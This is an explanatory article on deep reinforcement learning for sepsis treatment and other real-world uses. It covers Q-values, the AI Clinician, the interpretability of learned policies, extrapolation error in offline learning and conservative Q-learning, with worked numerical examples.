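# Deep reinforcement learning in healthcare and the interpretability of learned policies

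## What is a learned policy, and why is a deep one hard to read?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to choose actions one after another to maximise a total numerical reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the system stores what it learns in a neural network, a large mathematical function whose internal numbers are adjusted during training. The method became famous through games, but since the mid-2010s researchers have also applied it to medicine, where the action may be a drug dose or a ventilator setting and the reward depends on how the patient fares.

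Training produces a policy, the rule the system uses to choose an action based on what it observes. A doctor who receives advice from such a rule will reasonably want to know what it is. With a deep policy, the rule is hard to work out even though every number in the network is open to inspection.

### Sepsis and its treatment

Much of the medical work concerns sepsis. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, attributes this to sepsis's step-by-step treatment, grave outcomes and large collections of hospital records. Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016), in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)*, define sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated response to infection, meaning that the body's reaction to an infection injures its own organs. In septic shock, the more dangerous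 form, patients who have received enough fluid still need drugs to keep mean arterial pressure at 65 mm Hg and still have raised blood lactate. More than 40% of these patients die in hospital.

Intravenous fluid, usually a salt solution dripped into a vein, restores fluid volume in the bloodstream. A vasopressor is a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Doctors normally start with norepinephrine and add vasopressin, another vasopressor, when the norepinephrine dose keeps rising. In mechanical ventilation, a machine moves air in and out of the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone.

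The SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) grades six organ systems (lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys) from 0 to 4. A rise of 2 points or more in a patient with an infection counts as sepsis. A recent revision, described in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, keeps the six systems and the grades but changes some of the thresholds, so old and new totals are not interchangeable.

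Doctors do not have firm evidence on how much fluid and vasopressor to give patients with sepsis. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's international guidelines (2026) suggest giving fluid first, then a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low, but rate the certainty of the evidence for that order as very low. If circulation is still poor after the initial fluid, they allow either a generous or a sparing approach to giving more. This uncertainty is a large part of why researchers turned to reinforcement learning.

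### States, actions, rewards and values

The state is what the system observes at a given moment, such as a patient's latest blood pressure and lab results. An action is something the system can do, and the reward is a single number that scores the result. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook (2018), notes that a policy can be as simple as a lookup table from states to actions.

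In medical studies the reward often comes only once, at the end. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, gave their system +15 if the patient survived the hospital stay, −15 if the patient died, and 0 at every step before that. To compare rewards that arrive at different times, the learner adds them into a discounted return, which shrinks later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

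return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes now, 9 one step later and 8.1 two steps later. The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking that action now and following a given policy afterwards. Once the learner has the Q-values of the best possible policy, it can follow that policy by taking the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

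An invented example shows where the numbers come from. It is modelled on one in a later chapter of the textbook, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, about a can-collecting robot whose battery is either high or low. The patient is either stable or has low blood pressure, and each day the doctor either watches or gives a vasopressor. The reward is 10 if the patient goes home alive, 0 if the patient dies, and 0 for each day before either outcome.

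| State | Action | By the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Watch | 80% go home, 20% drop to low pressure |
| Stable | Vasopressor | All stay stable, but nobody goes home on the drip |
| Low pressure | Watch | 50% become stable, 50% die |
| Low pressure | Vasopressor | 90% become stable, 10% die |

The Q-value of an action is the reward it brings at once plus γ times the best Q-value available in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. This is the Bellman equation:

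Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Start with all four Q-values at zero and apply the equation again and again. In round one, only watching a stable patient earns anything: 0.8 × 10 = 8. In round two that 8 reaches the low-pressure state, where the vasopressor is now worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 8 = 6.48 and watching 0.9 × 0.5 × 8 = 3.6. In round three, watching a stable patient rises to 8 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 6.48 = 9.17, because a patient whose pressure drops may still recover and go home. After a few more rounds the values settle.

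| State | Q-value of watching | Q-value of the vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 9.37 | 8.43 |
| Low pressure | 4.21 | 7.59 |

So the best policy is to watch a stable patient and treat low blood pressure, and anyone can read it from the table. Giving the vasopressor brings no reward that day, and all its value comes from making a later discharge more likely. A bandit, a simpler form of reinforcement learning that picks actions for near-term reward, would have no basis for preferring either action at low blood pressure if it counted only same-day reward.

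A real learner does not know the odds in the first table. Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, works from observed steps instead. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives its update rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α (alpha), the learning rate, sets how far one observation moves the estimate. Suppose the entry for giving the vasopressor at low pressure is 6, α is 0.1, and a patient who receives the drug moves to the stable state, currently valued at 9. This observation gives an estimate of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the entry moves a tenth of the way from 6 to 8.1, to 6.21. If the patient had died, the entry would have dropped to 5.4.

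### How this differs from predicting risk

Many hospital algorithms only predict risk and don't choose treatments, as a policy does. In the invented example, about 12% of patients with low blood pressure eventually die if their doctors follow the best policy, and about 56% die if their doctors only ever watch. A risk model might therefore predict 12% if it was trained in a hospital that follows the best policy, and 56% if it was trained in one that only watches. Both predictions could be perfectly accurate, but a doctor couldn't tell from either one which treatment to give.

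Researchers also can't simply train a model on examples of correct treatment, as they would to recognise tumours in scans, because this approach, supervised learning, needs somebody to label the right action in each case. Raghu and colleagues chose reinforcement learning for sepsis because the medical literature does not establish what good treatment is, and because the method can in principle find a better strategy than the one in the examples.

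In online reinforcement learning, the textbook version, the learner finds good actions by trying them. This requires exploration, which means taking some actions whose results the system cannot yet estimate well. Exploration is harmless for a chess program, but on a ward, as Zhao notes, unsafe exploration is unacceptable. Most medical work therefore uses offline reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm learns from a fixed set of records and never tries an action of its own. The treating clinicians chose the recorded actions, and their way of choosing is called the behaviour policy.

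### From a table to a network

A table for two states and two actions holds four numbers. Raghu and colleagues described each patient by 47 measurements for every four-hour period and allowed 25 actions, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. Even if each measurement could only be high or low, there would be 2⁴⁷ possible states, about 140 trillion. The records covered 17,898 patients, so nearly every row of such a table would stay empty.

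One solution is to group similar patients. For a comparison model, the team sorted the measurements into 1,250 clusters and kept a table with an entry for each combination of cluster and action, 31,250 in all. But this model cannot distinguish between patients in the same cluster.

The deep version keeps all 47 numbers and replaces the table with a function. Each of the 128 units in the network's first layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results, and leaves a positive sum roughly as it is but halves a negative one. A second layer of 128 units does the same to the outputs of the first. A final stage turns the results into 25 Q-values, one for each action, and the policy picks the action with the highest value. Training still relies on the Bellman equation, but each observed step now shifts all the weights a little, instead of changing one table entry, so that the network's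 output moves closer to r + γ · max Q(s′, a′).

The network is harder to read than the table, even though it has no more weights up to the second layer (47 × 128 + 128 × 128 = 22,400) than the table has entries. This is because a weight has no meaning by itself, whereas a table entry is the value of one dose for one cluster of patients. Any one weight can affect all 25 Q-values for every patient, and its effect depends on the other weights and on which units have negative sums for that patient. The network may behave as if it followed a rule like "start norepinephrine if the pressure is still below 65 after fluids", but no particular weight or group of weights has to correspond to that rule.

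This sharing of weights also makes the network useful, because it lets the network produce a Q-value for a patient unlike any in the records, though that value may be inaccurate.

### What "opaque" can mean

Raghu and colleagues described their learned policies as "clinically interpretable". They supported this partly with a chart of recommended doses, added up over all the test patients, which showed among other things that the policies used vasopressors sparingly, much as the doctors had. The chart would not help a doctor who wanted to know why the system recommends a high dose for one particular patient. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that the field has no clear definition of interpretability. People who call a policy opaque may have any of three complaints in mind.

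People who call a policy hard to read may mean that nobody can read the rule as a whole. Kohler and colleagues approximated this difficulty by translating policies into plain step-by-step code and measuring its length. By this measure, a network is not always harder to read than a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions), because a compact network can translate into shorter code than a very deep tree.

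Or they may mean that nobody can give the reason for a single decision. Trees do better here because a reader has to follow only one branch. Kohler and colleagues found that trees also needed less computing time per action than networks, but computing time is only a rough proxy for whether someone can give a reason. A person with a calculator could work through every multiplication in the sepsis network, from the 47 measurements to the 25 Q-values, and get the same dose as the network without knowing why it was that dose.

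Policies without a neural network can have this problem too. One example is the AI Clinician, a well-known sepsis system from 2018 that sorts patients into 750 states. To show what drove its choices, its developers trained separate models to predict when the doctors and the system would give a drug, and ranked the measurements by their importance to those predictions. Replying to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) defended the ranking as a guide to the policy in general but agreed that it "does not provide interpretability at the level of an individual patient".

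The remaining complaint is that nobody can foresee what the policy will do in untested states. A hospital might want to know whether the policy would ever give the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with normal blood pressure. Software can sometimes check a whole range of states at once. For neural networks, however, the computation required grows exponentially with the number of weights, according to earlier theoretical work that Kohler and colleagues cite. This fits their own tests on simulated robots, in which the networks that were longer and slower to compute also took much longer to verify.

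Even a complete check of this kind covers only the policy's actions. Zhao points out that a new policy also changes which states occur. If it gives less fluid than doctors used to, patients will end up in conditions that are rare or absent in the old records, and a model that was accurate on those records may be unreliable there. A readable rule lets a reader work out the dose for any patient, but not how the patient will respond.

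### Interpretable policies and post-hoc explanations

Researchers have two broad ways of making a policy understandable, which *TREX* (2026) calls intrinsic and post-hoc. Intrinsic methods restrict the policy from the start to a form that people can follow, such as a short decision tree or a small program. Post-hoc methods explain the behaviour of an opaque network after it has been trained.

In a review of more than 250 papers, Saulières lists 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that train a readable surrogate, a simpler model that imitates an opaque policy. Whether a surrogate is the policy or only an explanation of it depends on how people use it. If a hospital discards the network and lets a surrogate tree recommend the doses, the tree is the policy, and anyone who reads it is reading the actual rule. If the network goes on recommending doses and staff consult the tree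 to understand them, the tree is a post-hoc explanation and may be wrong about the network.

The risk of error is greatest in unusual cases. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observes that a surrogate learns from examples of what the network did, so it may be inaccurate in novel situations. The survey also stresses that the explanation describes the approximation, not the original policy. Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what drives the policy's choices, is therefore important. Zhao warns that an explanation's plausibility is not evidence of its faithfulness. For example, an explanation that mentions low blood pressure will sound sensible to most doctors even if blood pressure had little effect on the network's output.

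Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes the whole policy, and a local one explains a single decision. Saulières adds an intermediate kind that covers a particular sequence of steps. For the invented patient, "watch when stable, treat when the pressure is low" is a global explanation. A local explanation might be that the doctor should give the vasopressor today because its Q-value is 7.59, compared with 4.21 for watching. Another might be that the advice would have been to watch if the pressure had been normal.

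A doctor at the bedside mostly needs local explanations, while a hospital deciding whether to install the system needs a global one. Local explanations are a poor substitute for a global one, because even a hundred sound explanations of past decisions don't establish what the policy will do with the next unusual patient.

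## Where is deep reinforcement learning used outside games?

Deep reinforcement learning already runs in products that many people use every day. Other uses have had only a few trials on real equipment or have been tested only in simulation, and reports of success often leave unclear which of these stages a use has reached.

### Chatbots, recommendations and ride-hailing

Deep reinforcement learning probably reaches the most people through the training of language models, the systems behind chatbots. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the reward scores the finished answer. In the method that shaped the first popular chatbots in 2022, people compared pairs of answers, a second network learned to predict which answer they would prefer, and its predictions served as the reward. Developers have since added rewards for results that a computer can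 check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a prominent example in January 2025. Training language models counts as production use, although most of the learning happens before release and users normally interact with a fixed policy.

Online platforms use reinforcement learning to decide what to show next, with clicks or viewing time as the reward. Google researchers reported in 2019 that a policy learned from logged behaviour was choosing among millions of videos on YouTube. In 2025 the Chinese video company Kuaishou reported that a recommender trained partly by reinforcement learning handled about a quarter of the requests in its main apps.

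Ride-hailing companies have used reinforcement learning to match drivers with passengers. Each match affects where drivers will be when the next requests come in. In 2020, DiDi described how it had added deep reinforcement learning to its dispatching in China. Lyft began using a reinforcement learning method in 2021, after weeks of alternating between the old and new methods in the same markets. Lyft could run such a test because a poor match usually delays someone by only a few minutes.

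### Robots, drones and balloons

Walking robots learn mostly in simulation, where they can fall over millions of times without damage. Some of this work has reached commercial products. In 2024 Boston Dynamics added a learned component to the walking software of Spot, the four-legged robot it sells. Racing drones are still experimental, but one from the University of Zurich beat three human champions in races flown in 2022, and one from Delft University of Technology beat human pilots at a competition in Abu Dhabi in 2025.

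Loon, a company owned by Google's parent, used deep reinforcement learning to steer the high-altitude balloons that provided its internet service. They change direction by rising or sinking into a wind that blows the right way. A policy trained in simulation successfully controlled real balloons, including in a 39-day experiment over the Pacific reported in 2020. Loon closed the following year because the business had failed.

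### Data-centre cooling

The cooling of data centres, the buildings that house computer servers, is an example of a policy moving from experiment to routine use. Google reported in 2016 that machine learning had cut its cooling energy by up to 40%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) attributes the figure to a neural network's recommendations and notes that critics later objected to its lack of peer review and reproducibility. Google then let the software adjust the cooling itself. According to ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI*, the system predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and passed its choices through safety checks, and a human could take over. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that savings at one company are a poor guide to savings elsewhere because the reported figures are not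 always comparable.

Meta uses deep reinforcement learning in production to cool data centers. The policy, a neural network, decides how much air the fans push into the server area. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a physics simulator that engineers built from the building's geometry, materials and equipment. Training starts from a recorded moment and tries different airflow settings in the simulator, and the network learns from the settings that earn the best reward. The simulator can also produce conditions missing from the records, such as unusual weather.

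In 2021 Meta let the network set the airflow directly in one data-centre region. Over the next couple of years the supply fans used 20% less energy on average, the site used 4% less water, and temperatures stayed within limits. The 20% applies only to those fans, so it isn't directly comparable with Google's 40%. According to Meta's *Closed Loop Cooling Explained* (2026), the company had extended the method to its air-cooled data centres by August 2026, though most of its newest AI centres use liquid cooling.

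Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, worked from operating records alone, as most medical researchers must. The team considered an accurate simulator of a server room too costly and impractical to build. Conventional controllers had produced the records, so they covered only a narrow range of situations. To make better use of the data, the team first trained a network to model how heat moves through the room, and required its predictions forwards and backwards in time to agree.

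The resulting policy read about 80 measurements every few minutes. In a room with 11 cooling units, it set the fan speed and water valve of each unit. The reward fell with the cube of fan speed, because a fan's power use grows at that rate, and fell further as temperatures passed their safety thresholds. In 2,000 hours of experiments in a commercial data centre, the policy saved 14–21% of cooling energy and broke no safety limit. The team ran fuller comparisons with other methods in a separate test room with 22 servers, because safety violations are unacceptable in a commercial centre.

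### Fusion

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped vacuum chamber in which magnets confine a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. Google DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022) reported that deep reinforcement learning had controlled the plasma in a real tokamak. Such work is still experimental. In October 2025, Google DeepMind was investigating how policies could spread heat safely in SPARC, a new tokamak (Google DeepMind, 2025). SPARC's builders expected to finish it in 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

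*Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (Sonker, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on models learned from about 16,000 past experiments at DIII-D, an American tokamak, then tested them there in two live experiments, each with a policy in control for two and a half seconds. The typical error was about 20% of the average target for the policy controlling the plasma's rotation speed and about 52% for the one controlling electron temperature. The team calls the runs demonstrations and notes that time on the machine is hard to get.

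In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) tested their controller only in simulation. The controller has to enlarge a small plasma touching the chamber wall and move it into a shape that the magnets hold clear of the wall. Across 1,024 simulated targets, it reached that shape in 86% of cases and held it to the end of the 1.2-second run in 58%. For the highest plasma currents, only 28% lasted to the end.

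In both projects, the designers could see what their policy did but had to infer why. In the rotation experiment, the policy slowed the plasma too much and then used microwave heating to speed it up again. Sonker and colleagues hypothesise that it had learned that this heating lowers the plasma's density, which leaves less mass to turn. In the simulated tokamak, the policy stretched the plasma much faster than its targets specified. Adishchev and colleagues argue that this made the move away from the wall smoother and more stable, but their reward function also gave heavy weight to completing that move.

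### What the successes share, and what medicine lacks

Most of these policies learned in a good simulator, got quick feedback, or both, and their mistakes did little harm or could be reversed. A bad recommendation wastes a moment of someone's attention, and an operator can turn the fans back up if a server room starts to warm. Although Zhan and colleagues had no simulator, and a failed tokamak experiment wastes scarce machine time, the researchers in each case could run the policy and measure the result soon afterwards.

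*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine obstacles that separate real systems from research simulations. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reorders the list and applies it to healthcare, among other fields. The table follows the 2020 paper's order and compares cooling with medical treatment, with some details taken from the sepsis system of Raghu and colleagues.

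| Obstacle | Data-centre cooling | Medical treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from limited samples | Frequent readings, but from a narrow range of conditions | Often few records, and no second attempt with the same patient |
| Delays | Operators can follow temperatures as they change | Effects may appear hours to months later |
| Many measurements and actions | About 80 measurements and 22 controls | 47 measurements and 25 dose combinations for sepsis |
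| Limits that must hold | Temperature thresholds | Maximum doses and allergies |
| Hidden or changing conditions | Worn pumps, build-up in pipes and vents | Patients differ, and records are incomplete |
| Several goals at once | Saving energy and keeping servers cool | Attacking the disease and sparing the patient |
| Acting in time | Minutes per decision | Four hours per decision for sepsis |
| Learning from someone else's records | Logs from conventional controllers | Records of clinicians' choices |
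| Explaining the policy | Operators want reassurance and need to trace failures | Clinicians need to know its long-term aims |

Cooling and medicine face nearly all the same obstacles, so the difference in their severity better explains why cooling has policies in production and medicine has so few. If a cooling policy starts to overheat a room, sensors detect it and a person can take over, whereas a drug dose may do harm that nobody notices for days and that may be permanent. Computing decisions in time is easier in medicine, where a sepsis policy has four hours for each one.

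Cooling plants are also easier to simulate than patients. Meta had a simulator good enough to control one important cooling setting soon after Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, in 2019, named cooling plants among the systems too complex to model properly. Its engineers could start from known physics and a building's specifications, but nobody has a comparable specification for a patient with sepsis.

Obstacles also make one another worse. When Dulac-Arnold and colleagues combined several in simulated robot tasks, two leading algorithms of the time failed quickly, even when each disturbance was mild. Explainability was the only one of the nine obstacles for which the team offered neither a formal definition nor a test environment. The 2019 paper had argued that it matters in practice because the people who run a system want to know what goal a policy's actions serve, especially if its approach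 is unexpected, and need to trace the cause when it fails.

### Three families of medical use

Research on medical uses has grown quickly since 2020. In *Beyond Prediction*, Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025) reviewed 246 articles on reinforcement learning in healthcare. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* (2025) covers only 46 studies, because it focused on personalised and step-by-step treatment and did not search engineering databases. Its studies are concentrated in hormone disorders such as diabetes, intensive care, cancer and behavioural health. Both reviews describe the difficulty of interpreting learned policies as a barrier to clinical use.

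Zhao divides reinforcement learning in healthcare by the kind of decision a policy makes: how to treat a patient, how to engage patients in their own care, or how to run a health service. Not all the systems use deep learning, and many in the last two groups are bandits.

Treatment policies choose drugs, doses or machine settings. Examples include the AI Clinician, which recommends fluids and vasopressors, and policies for mechanical ventilation. A typical study uses records from one or two intensive-care databases to compare the policy with doctors on estimated return, predicted outcomes or how often the two agree. The outcomes, such as survival, matter to patients, but the policy has usually not been used to treat anyone. The records can also mislead, because the sickest patients receive different treatment for reasons that the records capture only partly. Some of these systems only suggest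 ideas for research, while others advise a clinician or control a device directly. Zhao argues that more immediate and irreversible actions should require stronger evidence.

Engagement policies decide when to send reminders, coaching or suggestions to exercise. HeartSteps, a project that encourages physical activity through a phone, helped establish the micro-randomised trial, which repeatedly randomises whether each participant receives a message. The evidence comes from real people and includes a fair comparison, which most treatment studies lack. However, the trials usually measure a response soon after the message, such as a short walk, which may not lead to better long-term health. People also get used to repeated messages, and someone who stops answering may have given up on the app.

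Operations policies allocate staff, equipment and time across many people. They can schedule appointments, position ambulances or decide which mothers in an understaffed maternity ward should have their vital signs monitored. Researchers have treated the maternity problem as a restless bandit, a model for dividing limited attention among many people whose conditions keep changing whether or not they receive it. Researchers can test operations policies in detailed simulators of queues and shortages, but those simulators may omit how an organisation responds to the new policy. Choosing one patient also affects others, since a monitor in use on one patient is unavailable to the next.

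Zhao judges the field to be "rich in policies but poor in intervention evidence". This judgement is based on a selective reading of the literature through 2025, so it doesn't include a count of how many policies have reached patients. Zhao accepts that studies of old records can identify promising treatments and rule out policies that the data cannot support. The problem arises when researchers describe a high estimated return as better care.

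The acceptable amount of testing on people depends partly on whether mistakes can be undone. Zhao considers cautious online learning reasonable for a cheap phone message, whereas a drug or device may need prior evidence and close supervision. Allocation is harder to classify because one missed outreach call is easy to correct, but a policy that repeatedly passes over the same group can lead to serious inequality over time.

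## How is a treatment policy learned from hospital records?

Most work on sepsis follows a method that Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2016 and published in full as the AI Clinician (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*). The AI Clinician looks up its recommendations in a table with a row for each group of similar patients, and uses no neural network. Deep versions, which began to appear in 2017, replaced the table with a neural network but kept most of the earlier steps, in which people decide which data the algorithm receives, what it may recommend and what counts as success.

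### Preparing the records

The team took its training patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston teaching hospital. To apply the Sepsis-3 definition, it inferred that doctors suspected an infection if they prescribed antibiotics and took a sample for culture close together in time, and it dated the start of sepsis to whichever came first. It excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because the algorithm would have learned from decisions that were no longer meant to keep the patient alive. The team used 80% of the remaining 17,083 admissions for training.

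Each record ran from up to 24 hours before the start of sepsis to 48 hours after it. The team divided this period into four-hour steps, at most 18 per patient. Within each step, it averaged measurements such as heart rate and added up quantities such as urine output. It filled gaps by carrying the last measurement forward for a limited time, and filled any that remained with values from similar patients. Critics objected that four hours was too long, and *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning* (Böck, Malle and colleagues, 2022) later used one-hour steps.

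The AI Clinician describes each step with 48 variables and assigns it to one of 750 clusters, which serve as states. It does this with k-means, an algorithm that groups data points around a chosen number of centres. Two further states stand for death and discharge. More clusters would have described patients more finely but left too few examples in each. The method also assumes that the current state and dose are enough to predict what comes next, so it treats two patients in the same cluster as identical even if one has been improving for a day and the other has been getting worse.

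K-means clustering gives a slightly different grouping each time it runs. Komorowski and colleagues built 500 models from different groupings and kept the one with the best estimated performance. Böck and colleagues considered this search ill-advised. They chose among 950 groupings by splitting the records in half and checking whether a cluster that looked dangerous under the doctors' treatment in one half also looked dangerous in the other. They had first tried this comparison with the best possible treatment instead of the doctors', but it failed because the supposedly best action in one half sometimes never occurred in the other.

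The AI Clinician's actions are dose levels, five for each drug. The lowest level is no drug, and the other four each contain a quarter of the doses that doctors gave. The team converted doses of different vasopressors into equivalent doses of norepinephrine.

| Level | Fluid over four hours (mL) | Highest vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
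| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | Over 530 | Over 0.45 |

Combining the levels gives a five-by-five grid of 25 actions. The top fluid level is broad, so 600 mL and 3 litres count as the same action. When the policy picks a level, the system recommends the median dose within it.

The reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards. The discount factor was 0.99, so for a patient with all 18 steps, the final +100 counts for about 84 at the first step. Other sepsis studies give rewards for changes in organ function during treatment. Reward definitions vary enough that Luo (2025), in *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, standardised them before comparing algorithms.

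### Learning the values in a table

With 750 states and 25 actions, the AI Clinician could estimate the chance of each outcome by counting. Suppose doctors gave a certain dose 50 times to patients in one cluster, and 40 of those patients were in a second cluster four hours later. The estimated chance of that move is 80%. The team ignored any move it had seen fewer than five times, which limited the policy to treatments that doctors used fairly often.

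Policy iteration starts with a random policy and calculates the value of every state under it, using transition probabilities estimated from counts in the records. It then changes the action for each state to the one with the highest Q-value, recalculates the values, and repeats until no action changes.

The team applied the finished policy to the records of 79,073 admissions at 128 other American hospitals. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. Patients had received a vasopressor 17% of the time, while the policy recommended one 30% of the time. These patients had already been treated, so nobody received the recommended doses.

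Other groups adopted the method with little change. *Machine learning-guided early treatment of sepsis* (Brant, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021) applied four-hour steps, clustered states and the same kind of grid to records from 14 hospitals in Pennsylvania.

### Replacing the table with a network

The first deep sepsis policies came from a team that included Komorowski. Its May 2017 system rewarded only the final outcome. In a second paper that November, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, kept the 15 points for survival or death but added a smaller reward at every step:

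r = −0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

with a further −0.025 if the SOFA score is above zero and has not changed. The function tanh flattens large changes, so that lactate can never contribute more than 2 points either way.

If a patient's SOFA score falls from 8 to 6 and lactate from 4 to 3, the fall in SOFA adds 0.25 to the reward and the fall in lactate adds 1.52, for a total of 1.77. By this formula, a one-unit fall in lactate is worth about as much as a 12-point fall in SOFA. This weighting is a medical judgement that the policy will reflect, and a reader can find it only in the reward.

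This reward is the r in the Q-learning target, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′). If the best Q-value in the patient's next state is 8 and γ is 0.99, the target is 1.77 + 7.92 = 9.69. If Q-values are stored in a table, a learning rate of 0.1 would move a current value of 9 to 9.07. If a network estimates them, training reduces the squared difference between its estimate of 9 and the target of 9.69.

Training a network on targets it computes itself is unstable, because every adjustment to the network also shifts the targets. Raghu and colleagues therefore computed the targets with a second copy of the network, updated only occasionally. They also used a double network to counter inflated Q-values. The main network picks the best next action and the copy estimates its value, so a single overestimate is less likely to affect both steps. Their "dueling" design splits each Q-value into a part for how well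 the patient is doing and a part for how good the action is. They also trained more often on the steps with the largest errors.

For test patients with SOFA scores up to 15, the policy again recommended vasopressors sparingly. Above 15, it differed from the doctors' practice, probably because the records included very few such patients, the team thought. The team advised that relying on the policy for these patients might be unwise, although the choice of dose is most pressing for them.

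A similar architecture can produce a quite different policy. In *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise*, a dueling double network recommended higher vasopressor doses than the doctors had given. Adding a component based on human expertise lowered the recommended doses in mild sepsis.

### Why rare treatments look too good

Suppose the network has to estimate the value of four vasopressor doses for one very sick patient. The numbers are invented, and the algorithm has no access to the true values.

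| Dose | Times doctors gave it to similar patients | True value | Network's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 5 | 5.1 |
| Low | 300 | 6 | 5.9 |
| Medium | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| High | 0 | 3 | 7 |

The estimates for the common doses are nearly right because hundreds of outcomes support them. The other two are little more than guesses. One is 4 too low and the other 4 too high, so the errors cancel out across the four doses. But the policy chooses the dose with the highest estimate, so it recommends the high dose, which is the worst of the four. With 25 actions, there are more guesses and a greater chance that one of them is far too high.

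The error then spreads to the previous step, whose target uses the same maximum and so contains 0.99 × 7 = 6.93 instead of 0.99 × 6 = 5.94. An action that doctors took hundreds of times now looks better than it is because it leads to a state with one inflated estimate. An online learner would try the high dose, get a poor result and lower its estimate, but an offline learner never gets that result because it can't try the dose.

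Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call this extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. To show its effect, they trained two networks with the same algorithm on the same data from a simulated hopping robot. One network controlled the robot while the data were being collected, and the other learned only from the recordings. The second did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates were unstable. Even when the recordings came from an expert controller, the offline learner soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, because it had overestimated their value.

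A double network helps when its two copies make different errors, but it does not solve this problem because neither copy has data on a dose that nobody gave. Fujimoto and colleagues instead limited the learner to actions resembling those in the data. The AI Clinician's rule about moves seen fewer than five times places a similar limit on a learner that uses a table.

### Conservative Q-learning

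A widely used alternative leaves every action available but makes unsupported ones look worse. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual training error:

penalty = w × average of [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action) ]

The sum runs over all actions available in a state, and the average over the recorded steps. The weight w sets the strength of the penalty. Papers usually write it as α, which they also use for the learning rate. The first term is a smooth version of the maximum, so the largest Q-value in each state dominates it. The second term is the Q-value of the action the doctor took.

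With the four estimates above, the first term is 7.39. If the doctor gave the low dose, the penalty before weighting is 7.39 − 5.9 = 1.49. Training can reduce this penalty by lowering the first term or raising the second. About two-thirds of the downward pressure falls on the estimate for the high dose. The estimate for the low dose cannot change much, because the ordinary training error ties it to hundreds of recorded outcomes. The high dose has no such outcomes to keep its estimate up, so its estimate falls until the low dose has the highest one.

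Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough weight on the penalty, the estimated value of the policy as a whole is very likely to be no higher than its true value. This guarantee does not cover each action separately, so the estimated value of a treatment that doctors often use may still be too high. An earlier form of the penalty only lowered values, and its guarantee did cover each action, but the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that it tends to underestimate values too much. The method is still somewhat too cautious by design, because the penalty would have lowered the estimated value of the high dose even if it had been an excellent treatment that doctors had overlooked.

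Kaushik, Kummetha and colleagues (2022), in *A Conservative Q-Learning approach for handling distribution shift in sepsis treatment strategies*, added the penalty to the November 2017 sepsis network with a weight of 0.1. For patients with SOFA scores above 15, the new policy recommended high vasopressor doses, as the doctors had, and matched their practice more closely than the original network did. The team made this comparison from charts and did not estimate how patients would fare. The closer match suggests that the penalty worked as intended, but a policy that only copied the doctors would match them even more closely.

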